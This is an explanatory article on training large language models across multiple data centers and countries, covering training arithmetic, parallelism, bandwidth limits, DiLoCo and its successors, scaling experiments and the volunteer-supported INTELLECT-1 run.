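# Training large AI models across many sites and across borders

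## Why large models are usually trained in one place

Companies that build large AI models usually train each one in a single data center, or in a few buildings close together, on thousands of chips connected by fast cables. The chips exchange so much data, so often, that ordinary long-distance links would leave them idle most of the time. Since about 2023, researchers have found ways to reduce this exchange. Large companies have since trained single models across several sites, and groups of strangers have done so over the internet. This matters to engineers because electricity for the biggest clusters is hard to find in one place, and to governments because many proposals for overseeing AI assume that a large training run happens in a few large, visible facilities.

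Pretraining demands the most from the network. It is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which sit in layers. Pretraining adjusts them over many thousands of steps. In each step the chips take a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the layers in order. This is the forward pass. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters and hands the results, its activations, to the next layer. At the end comes a prediction for every next token, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The resulting list is the gradient.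 It is as long as the list of parameters, which turns out to be the root of the whole problem. Last comes the update, in its simplest form:

new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers commonly train large models with Adam, a more elaborate method that also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares.

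A simple rule gives the total arithmetic. If a model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, its training compute is about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put the cost at about 6N per token, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explained where the six comes from. In the forward pass each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass costs twice that, because it needs derivatives both for the parameters and for the activations. The rule ignores part of the cost of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. That part grows with the length of the text. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook How To Scale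 Your Model, it starts to dominate only at around 64,000 tokens for a model whose layers pass on about 8,000 numbers per token.

For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, the same textbook estimates that 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about 44 days to do this. At that rate, a single chip would need nearly 1,100 years.

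For mixture-of-experts models, N counts only the parameters that each token uses, because these models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). With 14.8 trillion tokens, its pretraining comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gradient still covers all 671 billion parameters, so training such a model requires sending more data per unit of computation than training an ordinary one.

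### Splitting the data, splitting the model

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Several replicas, each a full copy of the model, compute gradients on different parts of the batch. They then average these gradients and all apply the same update. If the parts are equal in size, the average is exactly the gradient that one machine would compute from the whole batch. In ordinary data parallelism, the replicas exchange gradients after every batch because their weights would otherwise diverge.

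The forward pass needs no communication. During the backward pass, the machines run an all-reduce, an operation that adds up everyone's gradients and gives everyone the total. In the usual ring version, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of K machines sends and receives 2(K − 1)/K times the size of the gradient, or close to twice its size when K is large. That amount does not depend on how much text a machine has just processed, so a bigger batch gives the chips more to compute for the same traffic. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, another chapter of the textbook, calculates that groups of TPU chips connected by an ordinary data-center network need at least about 71,000 tokens per group per step for the exchange to finish while the chips are still computing. Batches of several million tokens are well above that threshold.

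Developers can enlarge the batch to make up for slow links, but only up to a point. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI describes a critical batch size beyond which more text per step barely improves the gradient.

Data parallelism also runs into a wall of memory. In mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit master copy for accuracy, a model with Adam takes up about 16 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, gave the accounting that others still use:

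- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master copy
- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages

*Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) applies the rule of 16 bytes per parameter to a 535-billion-parameter model from the AI organization Open Athena. The model needs almost 8 TiB of memory, and one Nvidia B200 chip has 185 GiB, so it would fill more than forty chips before processing any text. Processing text takes further memory for activations. The 16 bytes are only a convention. DeepSeek stored Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32 and saw no loss in quality, but no number format would make a model of this size fit on one chip.

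Model parallelism splits the model so that each machine holds only part of it. What the machines send each other depends on how the model is split. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the layers and passes activations to the next machine. In the backward pass, gradients with respect to those activations travel the other way. This takes little bandwidth, but machines wait for each other unless engineers feed in many small batches one after another. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, so the machines must assemble activations before and after each block of calculations and cannot proceed until they have. How To Scale Your Model estimates that tensor parallelism stops being worthwhile for most models beyond 8 to 16 chips. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips and sends each token's activations to the right experts and back. At DeepSeek, this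 communication took about as long as the computation, even inside one cluster. The company's engineers designed a new schedule to run the two at the same time, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

Large runs combine these methods, using model parallelism where the links are fastest and data parallelism between larger groups of chips. This arrangement suggests a way to spread a run over several sites, with a full replica of the model at each site and only gradients sent between them.

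### Bandwidth and latency

Two properties of a link decide whether this works. Bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and latency is the time a message takes to arrive. An exchange takes roughly

latency + (amount of data ÷ bandwidth)

Distance mainly affects latency. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in glass fiber, so Epoch AI calculated a delay of 24 milliseconds for a hypothetical 4,800-kilometer network of 23 data centers. The equipment at each site adds some delay too. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article in the publication Transformer, the researcher Ege Erdil stressed that every connection adds a fixed delay and that longer routes have more connections. Epoch AI puts this delay at about 28 microseconds per site, or less than a millisecond for all 23. In its scenario, a batch takes about five seconds to process, so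 latency is almost irrelevant for data parallelism.

The same 24-millisecond delay would make tensor parallelism impractical. With four exchanges per layer and 60 layers, it would add almost six seconds to every step, not counting the time to move data.

Bandwidth is the larger obstacle for data parallelism. In Epoch AI's hypothetical training run, the model has 72 trillion parameters, and its 16-bit gradients total 1.1 quadrillion bits. Sending them in about 190 milliseconds requires a link of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. A company can reach that bandwidth by laying more fiber, an option that a volunteer with a home connection doesn't have.

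Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what ordinary data parallelism would mean for that volunteer. Home connections typically upload at around 60 megabits per second. A model like DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, each gradient entry takes 32 bits, and the data must go out and come back:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days

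DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens per batch. At one update per batch, that makes about 235,000 updates. If each update took 8 days, the run would last about 5,000 years. DeepSeek's own pretraining took 54 days (2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips in one cluster), or about 20 seconds per update, including the computing.

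The next table shows how long the same 43 trillion bits would take to cross a single link of various kinds. The last two rows use the link speeds in Open Athena's cluster. Chips in a cluster divide the gradient among themselves, so each link carries only a share and the real exchange is much faster.

| Link | Speed | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 megabits per second | 8.3 days |
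| Business internet line | 10 gigabits per second | 72 minutes |
| InfiniBand, between racks | 400 gigabits per second | 1.8 minutes |
| NVLink, within a rack | 7,200 gigabits per second | 6 seconds |

The 5,000-year estimate is for the naive method and assumes that every home has room for a full replica, which takes nearly 10 TiB by the 16-byte rule. Using 16-bit gradients would halve the time, but training would still be impractical. Epoch AI finds that if participants accept ten minutes per exchange, the largest model they can train this way over home connections has about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Exchanging less often makes a bigger difference. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, replicas work alone for up to hundreds of steps between exchanges.

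Physics does not rule out distant sites for a company with its own fiber, but Epoch AI expects firms to prefer a single campus while they can get one. Long links add points of failure, every region has its own permits and labor market, and some future training method might need more communication than the fiber can carry. Power supply, however, is a reason to use several sites. Meta credits its recent Muse models to Prometheus, which *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes as a gigawatt-scale cluster, and few places on a grid can supply many times that much power. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that by November 2026 these limits were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link them across regions.

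### Distributed, decentralized, cross-border

A company that links its own data centers differs greatly from volunteers who pool their machines, even if both use the same algorithms. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate terms for the two because policy debates often confuse them. In distributed training, one entity coordinates several distant pools of chips. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not disclosed how far apart its sites were. Decentralized training uses computing power contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, which contributors trained together over the internet. xAI's Grok 3, trained by one company at one location, is an example of the traditional arrangement.

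The second definition is stricter than current practice. Kryś and colleagues note that no training protocol is fully decentralized yet, because some organization or server still coordinates the work. A test based on ownership is easier to meet. It counts a run as decentralized if independent participants own and contribute the machines, regardless of who coordinates the work. Epoch AI uses the term even more loosely, applying "decentralized" to its 23-site network although a single company could own all of it.

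Neither word implies that training crosses a border. Epoch AI's 23 sites are all in the eastern United States, and volunteers could all live in one country, while a single company could place half of a distributed run abroad. Kryś and colleagues warn that both kinds of training could make large runs harder to detect. A data center that holds a tenth of a run may look like any other data center of its size. Which government has a chance to detect a run depends on where the machines are.

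The hard case is a frontier run (one that uses about as much computation as the largest runs of its time) split across several countries. Can it be split without slow links making training take too long or lowering the model's quality too much? If so, would any of the host countries recognize it as a frontier run?

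## DiLoCo: synchronizing hundreds of times less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets each replica train alone for H steps before the replicas combine their results. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses an H of 500 in its main experiment. Each exchange carries as much data as one in ordinary data parallelism, but exchanges happen 500 times less often. A model like DeepSeek-V3, with its 235,000 updates, would need 470 exchanges. Over a home connection, at 8.3 days each, they would take almost 11 years instead of 5,000. Over a 10-gigabit business line, at 72 minutes each, they would take about 24 days, less than half the time DeepSeek spent on pretraining.

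Unlike data parallelism, DiLoCo does not reproduce the updates of a single machine, so it may produce a worse model with the same amount of computation. How much worse depends on H, on the number of replicas (M), and on the size of the model.

### One outer step

Training alternates between inner steps, which each replica takes alone, and outer steps, which combine the replicas. One round runs as follows:

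1. Every replica copies the shared parameters θ.
2. Replica m takes H inner steps on its own portion of the data and ends at θₘ. It uses AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.
3. The replica computes its change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The replicas average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. An outer optimizer applies Δ to θ as if it were a gradient.

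Papers call Δ the outer gradient or pseudo-gradient. The outer optimizer is Nesterov momentum, which keeps a buffer b of past changes, starting at zero. In the notation of *SNOO* (2025), a later paper on the same update, with μ for the momentum and η for the outer learning rate:

b ← μ × b + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (μ × b + Δ)

The momentum μ sets how much of the buffer carries over from one outer step to the next, and the outer learning rate η scales the whole update. Douillard and colleagues settled on μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7.

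Here is a first outer step with two replicas and a model of only two parameters:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Replica A after H steps | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Replica B after H steps | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Change in A | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change in B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average change | 0.3 | 0 |
| New shared model | 0.601 | 2.0 |

Both replicas lowered the first parameter, so the average keeps that change. They moved the second parameter in opposite directions, so those changes cancel. The momentum buffer for the first parameter becomes 0.3, and the outer optimizer lowers the parameter by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.399. Plain averaging would have lowered it by 0.3, to 0.7.

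The difference grows in later rounds. If the average change stayed at 0.3, the second move would be 0.569, and the moves would level off at 2.1, which is η ÷ (1 − μ) = 7 times the average change. If the average change flipped its sign every round, the size of the moves would settle at only 1.03 times that of the average change. Momentum therefore speeds up training along directions that persist from round to round and does little for those that keep reversing.

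Replicas send only their parameter changes over the network and keep Adam's running averages local. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing those averages too, which tripled the traffic without a significant gain. DiLoCo needs more memory because it also stores the last shared model and the momentum buffer. Counting the parameter itself and Adam's two averages, that makes five numbers per parameter instead of three.

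### From federated averaging to momentum

The idea of averaging separately trained models came from work on phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) presented federated averaging, a method for training on private data without collecting it. Each phone trains on its own data and sends back only an update to the model. This took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronizing at every step.

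Local SGD applies the same scheme to ordinary clusters, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simple update rule without Adam's running averages. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that machines which run SGD separately and occasionally average their parameters can converge as fast, per gradient computed, as machines that synchronize at every step. This can cut the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, or up to 1,000 for a run of a million steps. The proof covers convex problems, whose error surface has a single valley, so it is only a guide for neural networks, which are not convex.

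DiLoCo becomes local SGD if the inner optimizer is SGD, the outer learning rate is 1 and there is no momentum. The new θ is then the average of the replicas. Douillard and colleagues changed the inner optimizer to AdamW and the outer one to Nesterov momentum, and raised H from the 20 or fewer steps common in earlier work to several hundred. They credit the outer Nesterov step to an earlier method, FedMom, but FedMom's test used two replicas, a one-layer network and an exchange every 20 steps.

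The case for momentum rests mostly on experiments. Douillard and colleagues tuned several outer optimizers separately and found that Nesterov momentum did best, while plain averaging and Adam did poorly. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues later measured the effect of momentum in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), using a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.881, DiLoCo without momentum 2.990, and DiLoCo with momentum 2.950. Momentum therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between DiLoCo and data parallelism. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) proved that an outer Nesterov step makes the error from drifting replicas fall faster with the number of rounds than in standard local SGD, but the proof assumes a simpler inner optimizer than the AdamW used in DiLoCo.

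### The experiment of 2023

Douillard and colleagues first trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps on C4, a public dataset of web text. They then continued with eight DiLoCo replicas for 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500, and compared the resulting perplexity with that from other ways of using those steps. Perplexity is the mathematical constant e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

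| Method | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with 8 times the batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica with 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism at equal computation while communicating 500 times less. But the bottom row shows that spending the same computation on eight times as many small steps gave a better model than either method, though it took eight times as long. Making the batch eight times larger was wasteful for a model this small, which made the data-parallel baseline easier to beat.

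DiLoCo's performance declined only slightly under harsher conditions. Increasing H from 50 to 1,000 steps between synchronizations raised perplexity by 2.9%. Giving the replicas different kinds of text made little difference to the final model. Randomly dropping half of the replicas' messages raised perplexity by 2.1%.

Adding replicas gave diminishing returns. Perplexity was 15.02 with eight replicas, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Each replica added its own computation and data in this test, so the run with 64 replicas used eight times as much of both as the run with eight to lower perplexity by 0.06. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that their largest model, with 400 million parameters, was about a thousandth of the size of the leading models of the time.

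### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent between sites, but not the peak bandwidth they need. The link between two sites sits idle for hundreds of steps, then has to carry the whole model while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) introduces three changes to address this.

They began by cutting the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizing the fragments at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, one fragment synchronizes at steps 100 and 200, and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic stays the same. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so peak traffic falls to an eighth.

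The replicas also keep training while a fragment is on its way. When the combined version arrives some steps later, each replica mixes it with its own newer version, for instance half and half. This gives each message more time to arrive, so a slower connection is enough, though the size of each message and the total amount of data sent stay the same. In tests with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. In a simulation, delays longer than five steps brought little further benefit.

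Finally, the replicas send each number in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the rough size, and add up what they receive in 32 bits. This reduces both total and peak traffic, with no loss of quality in the tests. Setting some of the numbers to zero worked clearly worse in the same tests, although *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) later introduced SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest numbers.

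| Technique | Total traffic | Peak traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange every H steps | Falls by a factor of H | Unchanged |
| Fragments | Unchanged | Falls by the number of fragments |
| Training during the exchange | Unchanged | Same data, with more time to send it |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | Falls by a factor of 4 | Falls by a factor of 4 |

The full Streaming DiLoCo method trained a billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens with 1.10 terabytes of traffic, compared with 441 terabytes for data parallelism. Synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100) cut traffic by a factor of 100, and sending 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers cut it by another factor of 4. The final loss was 2.66, against 2.67 for data parallelism. With ten times as much text, both methods reached 2.45. They also scored similarly on two of three question-answering tests, but the Streaming DiLoCo model scored about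 two points lower on the third.

Douillard and colleagues also simulated how long the shorter run would take over a line of 1 gigabit per second. It would take 109 hours with data parallelism and 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 0.67 hours if communication took no time. For a model of 100 billion parameters, they estimated that Streaming DiLoCo would need a line of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while data parallelism would need about 300 gigabits per second. The required bandwidth barely grows with model size, because each step takes longer with a larger model, which leaves more time to send data.

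These results are for two replicas, the easiest case. Douillard and colleagues wrote that the most needed next step was to scale to more replicas while keeping the total amount of text the same.

### The scaling laws

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, took that step at Google. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, and searched for the best settings in each case. They then fitted formulas for the loss and the best settings, and used these to configure two larger models, of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The total number of tokens was 20 times the number of parameters regardless of the number of replicas, whereas in the 2023 test each new replica brought more text. H was 30 in most runs.

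The table gives the difference in loss from data parallelism for some of these sizes. A minus sign means that DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
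| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More replicas raise the loss at almost every model size, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight replicas, it fell from 3.9% to 1.1%. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, beat data parallelism at every size. The outer momentum step therefore seems useful on its own, and a company with one large data center could use it too.

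DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than data parallelism does, and its best batch size grows with the number of replicas. According to the fitted formulas, the best batch size for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 2.4 times as large with two replicas as with data parallelism, and about 3.5 times as large with eight. For a fixed amount of text, a larger batch means fewer sequential steps, so a developer with enough chips can finish sooner. This would save time even inside a single data center.

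Charles and colleagues tried values of H, the number of steps between synchronizations, from 1 to 300. Synchronizing at every step (H = 1) gave the worst result. Above H = 1, the loss rose slowly with H, and more slowly for larger models. The best outer learning rate increased with both H and the number of replicas, M, but hardly depended on model size, so developers can tune it on a small model using less compute.

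In a simulation of a model like DeepSeek-V3, data parallelism needed a connection of 324 gigabits per second for the chips to spend half their time computing. DiLoCo needed 4.3 gigabits per second with H = 100 and 1.7 with H = 300. Even 1.7 gigabits per second is 28 times what a typical home connection can upload.

The fits are good enough to choose settings for a larger run, but they cannot show whether the penalty for several replicas vanishes at the frontier. The 10-billion-parameter run used 200 billion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one five-hundredth of the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The two largest models also depart from the trend. The formulas predict that DiLoCo with four replicas will match data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters and beat it in larger models, but in the actual runs its loss was 0.3% higher at both 4 and 10 billion.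 Charles and colleagues did not tune those runs individually, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the formulas underestimated the losses at 10 billion parameters by about 4%, more than ten times the differences between the methods.

### What the penalty costs in computation

Large models improve so slowly with scale that removing a 1% increase in loss takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI infers from Charles and colleagues' data that going from one replica to eight raises the loss as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

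A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs gives a way to check this, with N as the number of parameters:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one replica to eight multiplies the loss by 8^(0.0116), or about 1.024. A developer can make up for that with a model 8^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985) ≈ 1.28 times as large. The number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, so the computation rises by a factor of 1.28², or about 1.6, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

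But this formula applies the same penalty at every model size, while the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. Converted to computation in the same way, the gap between one and eight replicas is a factor of more than 2 at 35 million parameters and about 1.35 at 2.4 billion. The figure of 1.5 therefore describes a mid-sized model in these experiments. The penalty may be small for a few large sites. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas did as well as one, and four needed about 10 to 15% more computation. Nobody has measured the penalty for eight replicas at that size, let alone for the thousands to which Epoch AI extrapolates.

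### Why replicas drift apart

The replicas start each round identical, then drift apart because of the noise in each one's data. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far eight replicas of a 1.5-billion-parameter model strayed from their average. The largest distance was 65.5 with H = 100, 148.1 with H = 500 and 204.2 with H = 1,000. The distance grew almost exactly with the square root of H, as in a random walk. This agrees with the paper's bound on the squared distance, which is proportional to H.

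This drift need not ruin the average. Random wandering grows with the square root of H, while progress in a common direction can grow with H itself. This would explain an odd finding in the original DiLoCo experiments, where the replicas' changes pointed in more similar directions when H was larger. Long rounds still hurt training, because every replica spends most of the round working from outdated information about the others. In tests by Horoi and colleagues with eight replicas, raising H from 30 to 240 increased the loss from 2.950 to 3.008, even with the settings retuned for each value.

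Researchers disagree about whether synchronizing less often harms larger models more. Charles and colleagues found that it harms them less. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite. In their test, H = 1,000 barely affected a model of 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. For the largest, perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 18.65 with H = 100 and 28.17 with H = 1,000. The test's design probably explains much of this result. At about half a million tokens per step, 10 billion tokens make some 19,000 steps, or only 19 outer steps with H = 1,000. The outer learning rate also stayed at 0.7 throughout, whereas Charles and colleagues tuned it for each H and tested H only up to 300. A long run with large H and a large, well-tuned model would settle the question.

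The number of replicas is the harder problem. Horoi and colleagues compare an outer step to model merging, which combines several specialized versions of one model by adding up their changes. Merging works less well the more versions there are and the longer each has trained alone, because their changes interfere with one another, and the same happens in DiLoCo. For a model with 178 million parameters and H = 30, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4% higher than that of data parallelism when it used 8 replicas and 16.5% higher when it used 128.

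To reduce the interference, Horoi and colleagues adapted a technique from merging into a method called IsoLoCo. It treats the averaged change to each block of parameters as a matrix and breaks it down into independent directions of different strengths. Before the momentum step, it sets every direction's strength to their mean. This lowered the penalty with 128 replicas from 16.5% to 9.7%. Most of the benefit came from weakening the strongest directions. With eight replicas, that change alone lowered the loss from 2.950 to 2.894, close to the full method's 2.889, so a few dominant directions in the average apparently cause most of the interference. The advantage was smaller in the largest test, with a billion parameters and eight replicas, where IsoLoCo reached a loss of 2.421 and DiLoCo 2.450.

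Part of the trouble arises before the replicas have drifted. In these experiments the replicas split a fixed batch of 524,000 tokens, so each of 128 replicas sees about 4,000 tokens per step, or two passages of text. Its gradient is then mostly noise, and *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Adam makes this worse. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 4 and −2 for the same parameter. At its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so the replicas move the parameter equally far in opposite directions and the average change is zero. Data parallelism averages the gradients first, gets 1, and takes a full step. Belilovsky and colleagues found that having Adam average past gradients over more steps as batches shrink reduces the problem. Other inner optimizers, which even out the noise across directions, helped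 more. With 96 replicas, the best of them had a penalty up to 6 percentage points smaller than that of existing methods.

Small batches can also make training unstable. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, analyzed a simplified version of DiLoCo with SGD as the inner optimizer and a bowl-shaped error surface. For small outer steps, training stays stable roughly as long as

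η × κ ÷ ((1 − μ) × M) < 1

where κ measures the noise in the replicas' changes. The ratio η ÷ (1 − μ) is the same factor of 7 by which momentum speeds up steady progress, so the noise pays for the speed. Above a certain batch size per replica, a larger H eventually makes training more stable. Below it, a larger H makes training less stable, and the number of replicas needed to compensate can grow exponentially with H. Splitting a fixed batch among more replicas never improves stability. All this favors a few big sites, each with a large batch of its own, over many small ones.

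### Synchronizing without waiting for everyone

At each outer step in DiLoCo, all replicas must wait for each other. The usual all-reduce runs at the speed of the slowest link, and one broken connection can force all replicas to start it again. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets replicas train without staying in sync. Another approach is gossip, in which each replica averages only with a few others, and information spreads through the network over several rounds. *NoLoCo* (2025) replaced the global average with averages over small random groups.

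Factored Gossip DiLoCo splits the exchange between replicas into two parts. After each outer step, the replicas start averaging their parameters in the background while each begins the next H inner steps from its own latest version. At the end of the round, they can also average their newest changes in random pairs, but they must wait for the result. Each replica then applies its change to the averaged parameters that arrived during the round. The replicas never become exactly equal, but the background averaging keeps bringing them closer. Developers can skip the paired exchange to save time, though the replicas will then differ more.

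Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 100, and simulated how busy the chips would be with links of 200 megabits per second.

| Method | Time spent computing | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1% | 14.85 |
| DiLoCo | 53% | 15.52 |
| Background averaging and pairs | 66% | 15.60 |
| Background averaging only | 100% | 15.91 |

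At these speeds, training on a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks with background averaging alone and 29 weeks with DiLoCo. But if the link slows to 100 megabits per second, the background exchange no longer fits into 100 inner steps, and the version with pairs keeps the chips no busier than DiLoCo does. Each replica ran on a single chip, so the entire model had to fit in that chip's 40 gigabytes of memory.

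## INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2: models trained by contributors in several countries

Most of the bandwidth figures for DiLoCo come from simulations. Prime Intellect, a startup in San Francisco, ran the method over real internet connections, first on cloud servers in a few countries and then on servers that outsiders contributed. The company argued in *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) that open-source developers could not match big technology companies' clusters and would have to combine thousands of smaller ones around the world. It had just raised $5.5 million. Vincent Weisser of Prime Intellect told Fortune (2024) that its platform would work like a marketplace for chips, where users rate each provider's speed and reliability.

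### OpenDiLoCo

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, first repeated the 2023 experiment with a 150-million-parameter model, but trained it from scratch instead of starting from a partly trained model. After 88,000 steps, eight replicas with H = 500 reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data parallelism with the same computation. They then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 44,000 steps with four replicas, each on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

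| Method | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 11.85 |
| Data parallelism with 4 times the batch | 4× | 10.52 |
| DiLoCo, H = 125 | 4× | 10.76 |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 4× | 11.14 |

With H = 500, this run had only 88 outer steps. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that the replicas synchronized too rarely, because each step covered four times as much text as in the smaller experiment.

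*OpenDiLoCo* also used H = 500 to test the method over long distances. The four servers were in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, connected by links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The paper's workshop abstract gives the number of countries as four, but these locations are in three. The servers trained separately for about 67.5 minutes, then took 5 minutes on average to combine their changes, or 6.9% of the total time. The fastest server also lost some time waiting for the others, which had the same AI chips but different CPUs and memory.

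According to the abstract, DiLoCo is not necessarily a substitute for data parallelism, because it uses computation less efficiently in short runs. After only 44,000 steps of training the 150-million-parameter model, eight replicas were clearly worse than data parallelism, and four would have been the better choice. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that adding replicas does not speed up early training the way enlarging the batch in data parallelism does.

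### INTELLECT-1's contributors and their machines

Three months later, Prime Intellect invited outsiders to contribute to a run with about nine times as many parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens between October 10 and November 22, 2024. By the 6 × N × D rule, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth of the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model had the same design as Meta's smaller Llama 3 8B, but with more layers.

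The outer optimizer used the settings from the original DiLoCo paper, but H was set cautiously at 100. Before sending its changes, each server rounded every number to one of 256 values, so each number took 8 bits instead of 32. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the receivers added the numbers in 32 bits. The rounding and the rarer exchanges together cut traffic by a factor of 400.

Thirty contributors supplied the computing power. According to Prime Intellect's description of the model (2024), they included Prime Intellect itself, the research firm SemiAnalysis, many individuals listed under pseudonyms, and AI companies such as Hugging Face, Arcee AI and Hyperbolic. Jaghouar and colleagues count five countries on three continents (North America, Europe and Asia), but name only the United States.

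The run had thirty contributors, but at most 14 servers took part at once, in up to eight data centers. Each server had eight H100 chips, for a maximum of 112. In its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, Prime Intellect invited people to contribute through its platform and promised that using their own hardware would become easier later. Some contributors therefore probably paid for rented servers. If so, the run's funding was more decentralized than the ownership of its machines.

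Ordinary home computers could not have joined because a 10-billion-parameter model, at 16 bytes per parameter, needs 160 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. That is too much for one H100 but not for a server with eight. Each server split the model across its chips, which were connected by fast local links, and kept the additional numbers that DiLoCo stores in its ordinary memory.

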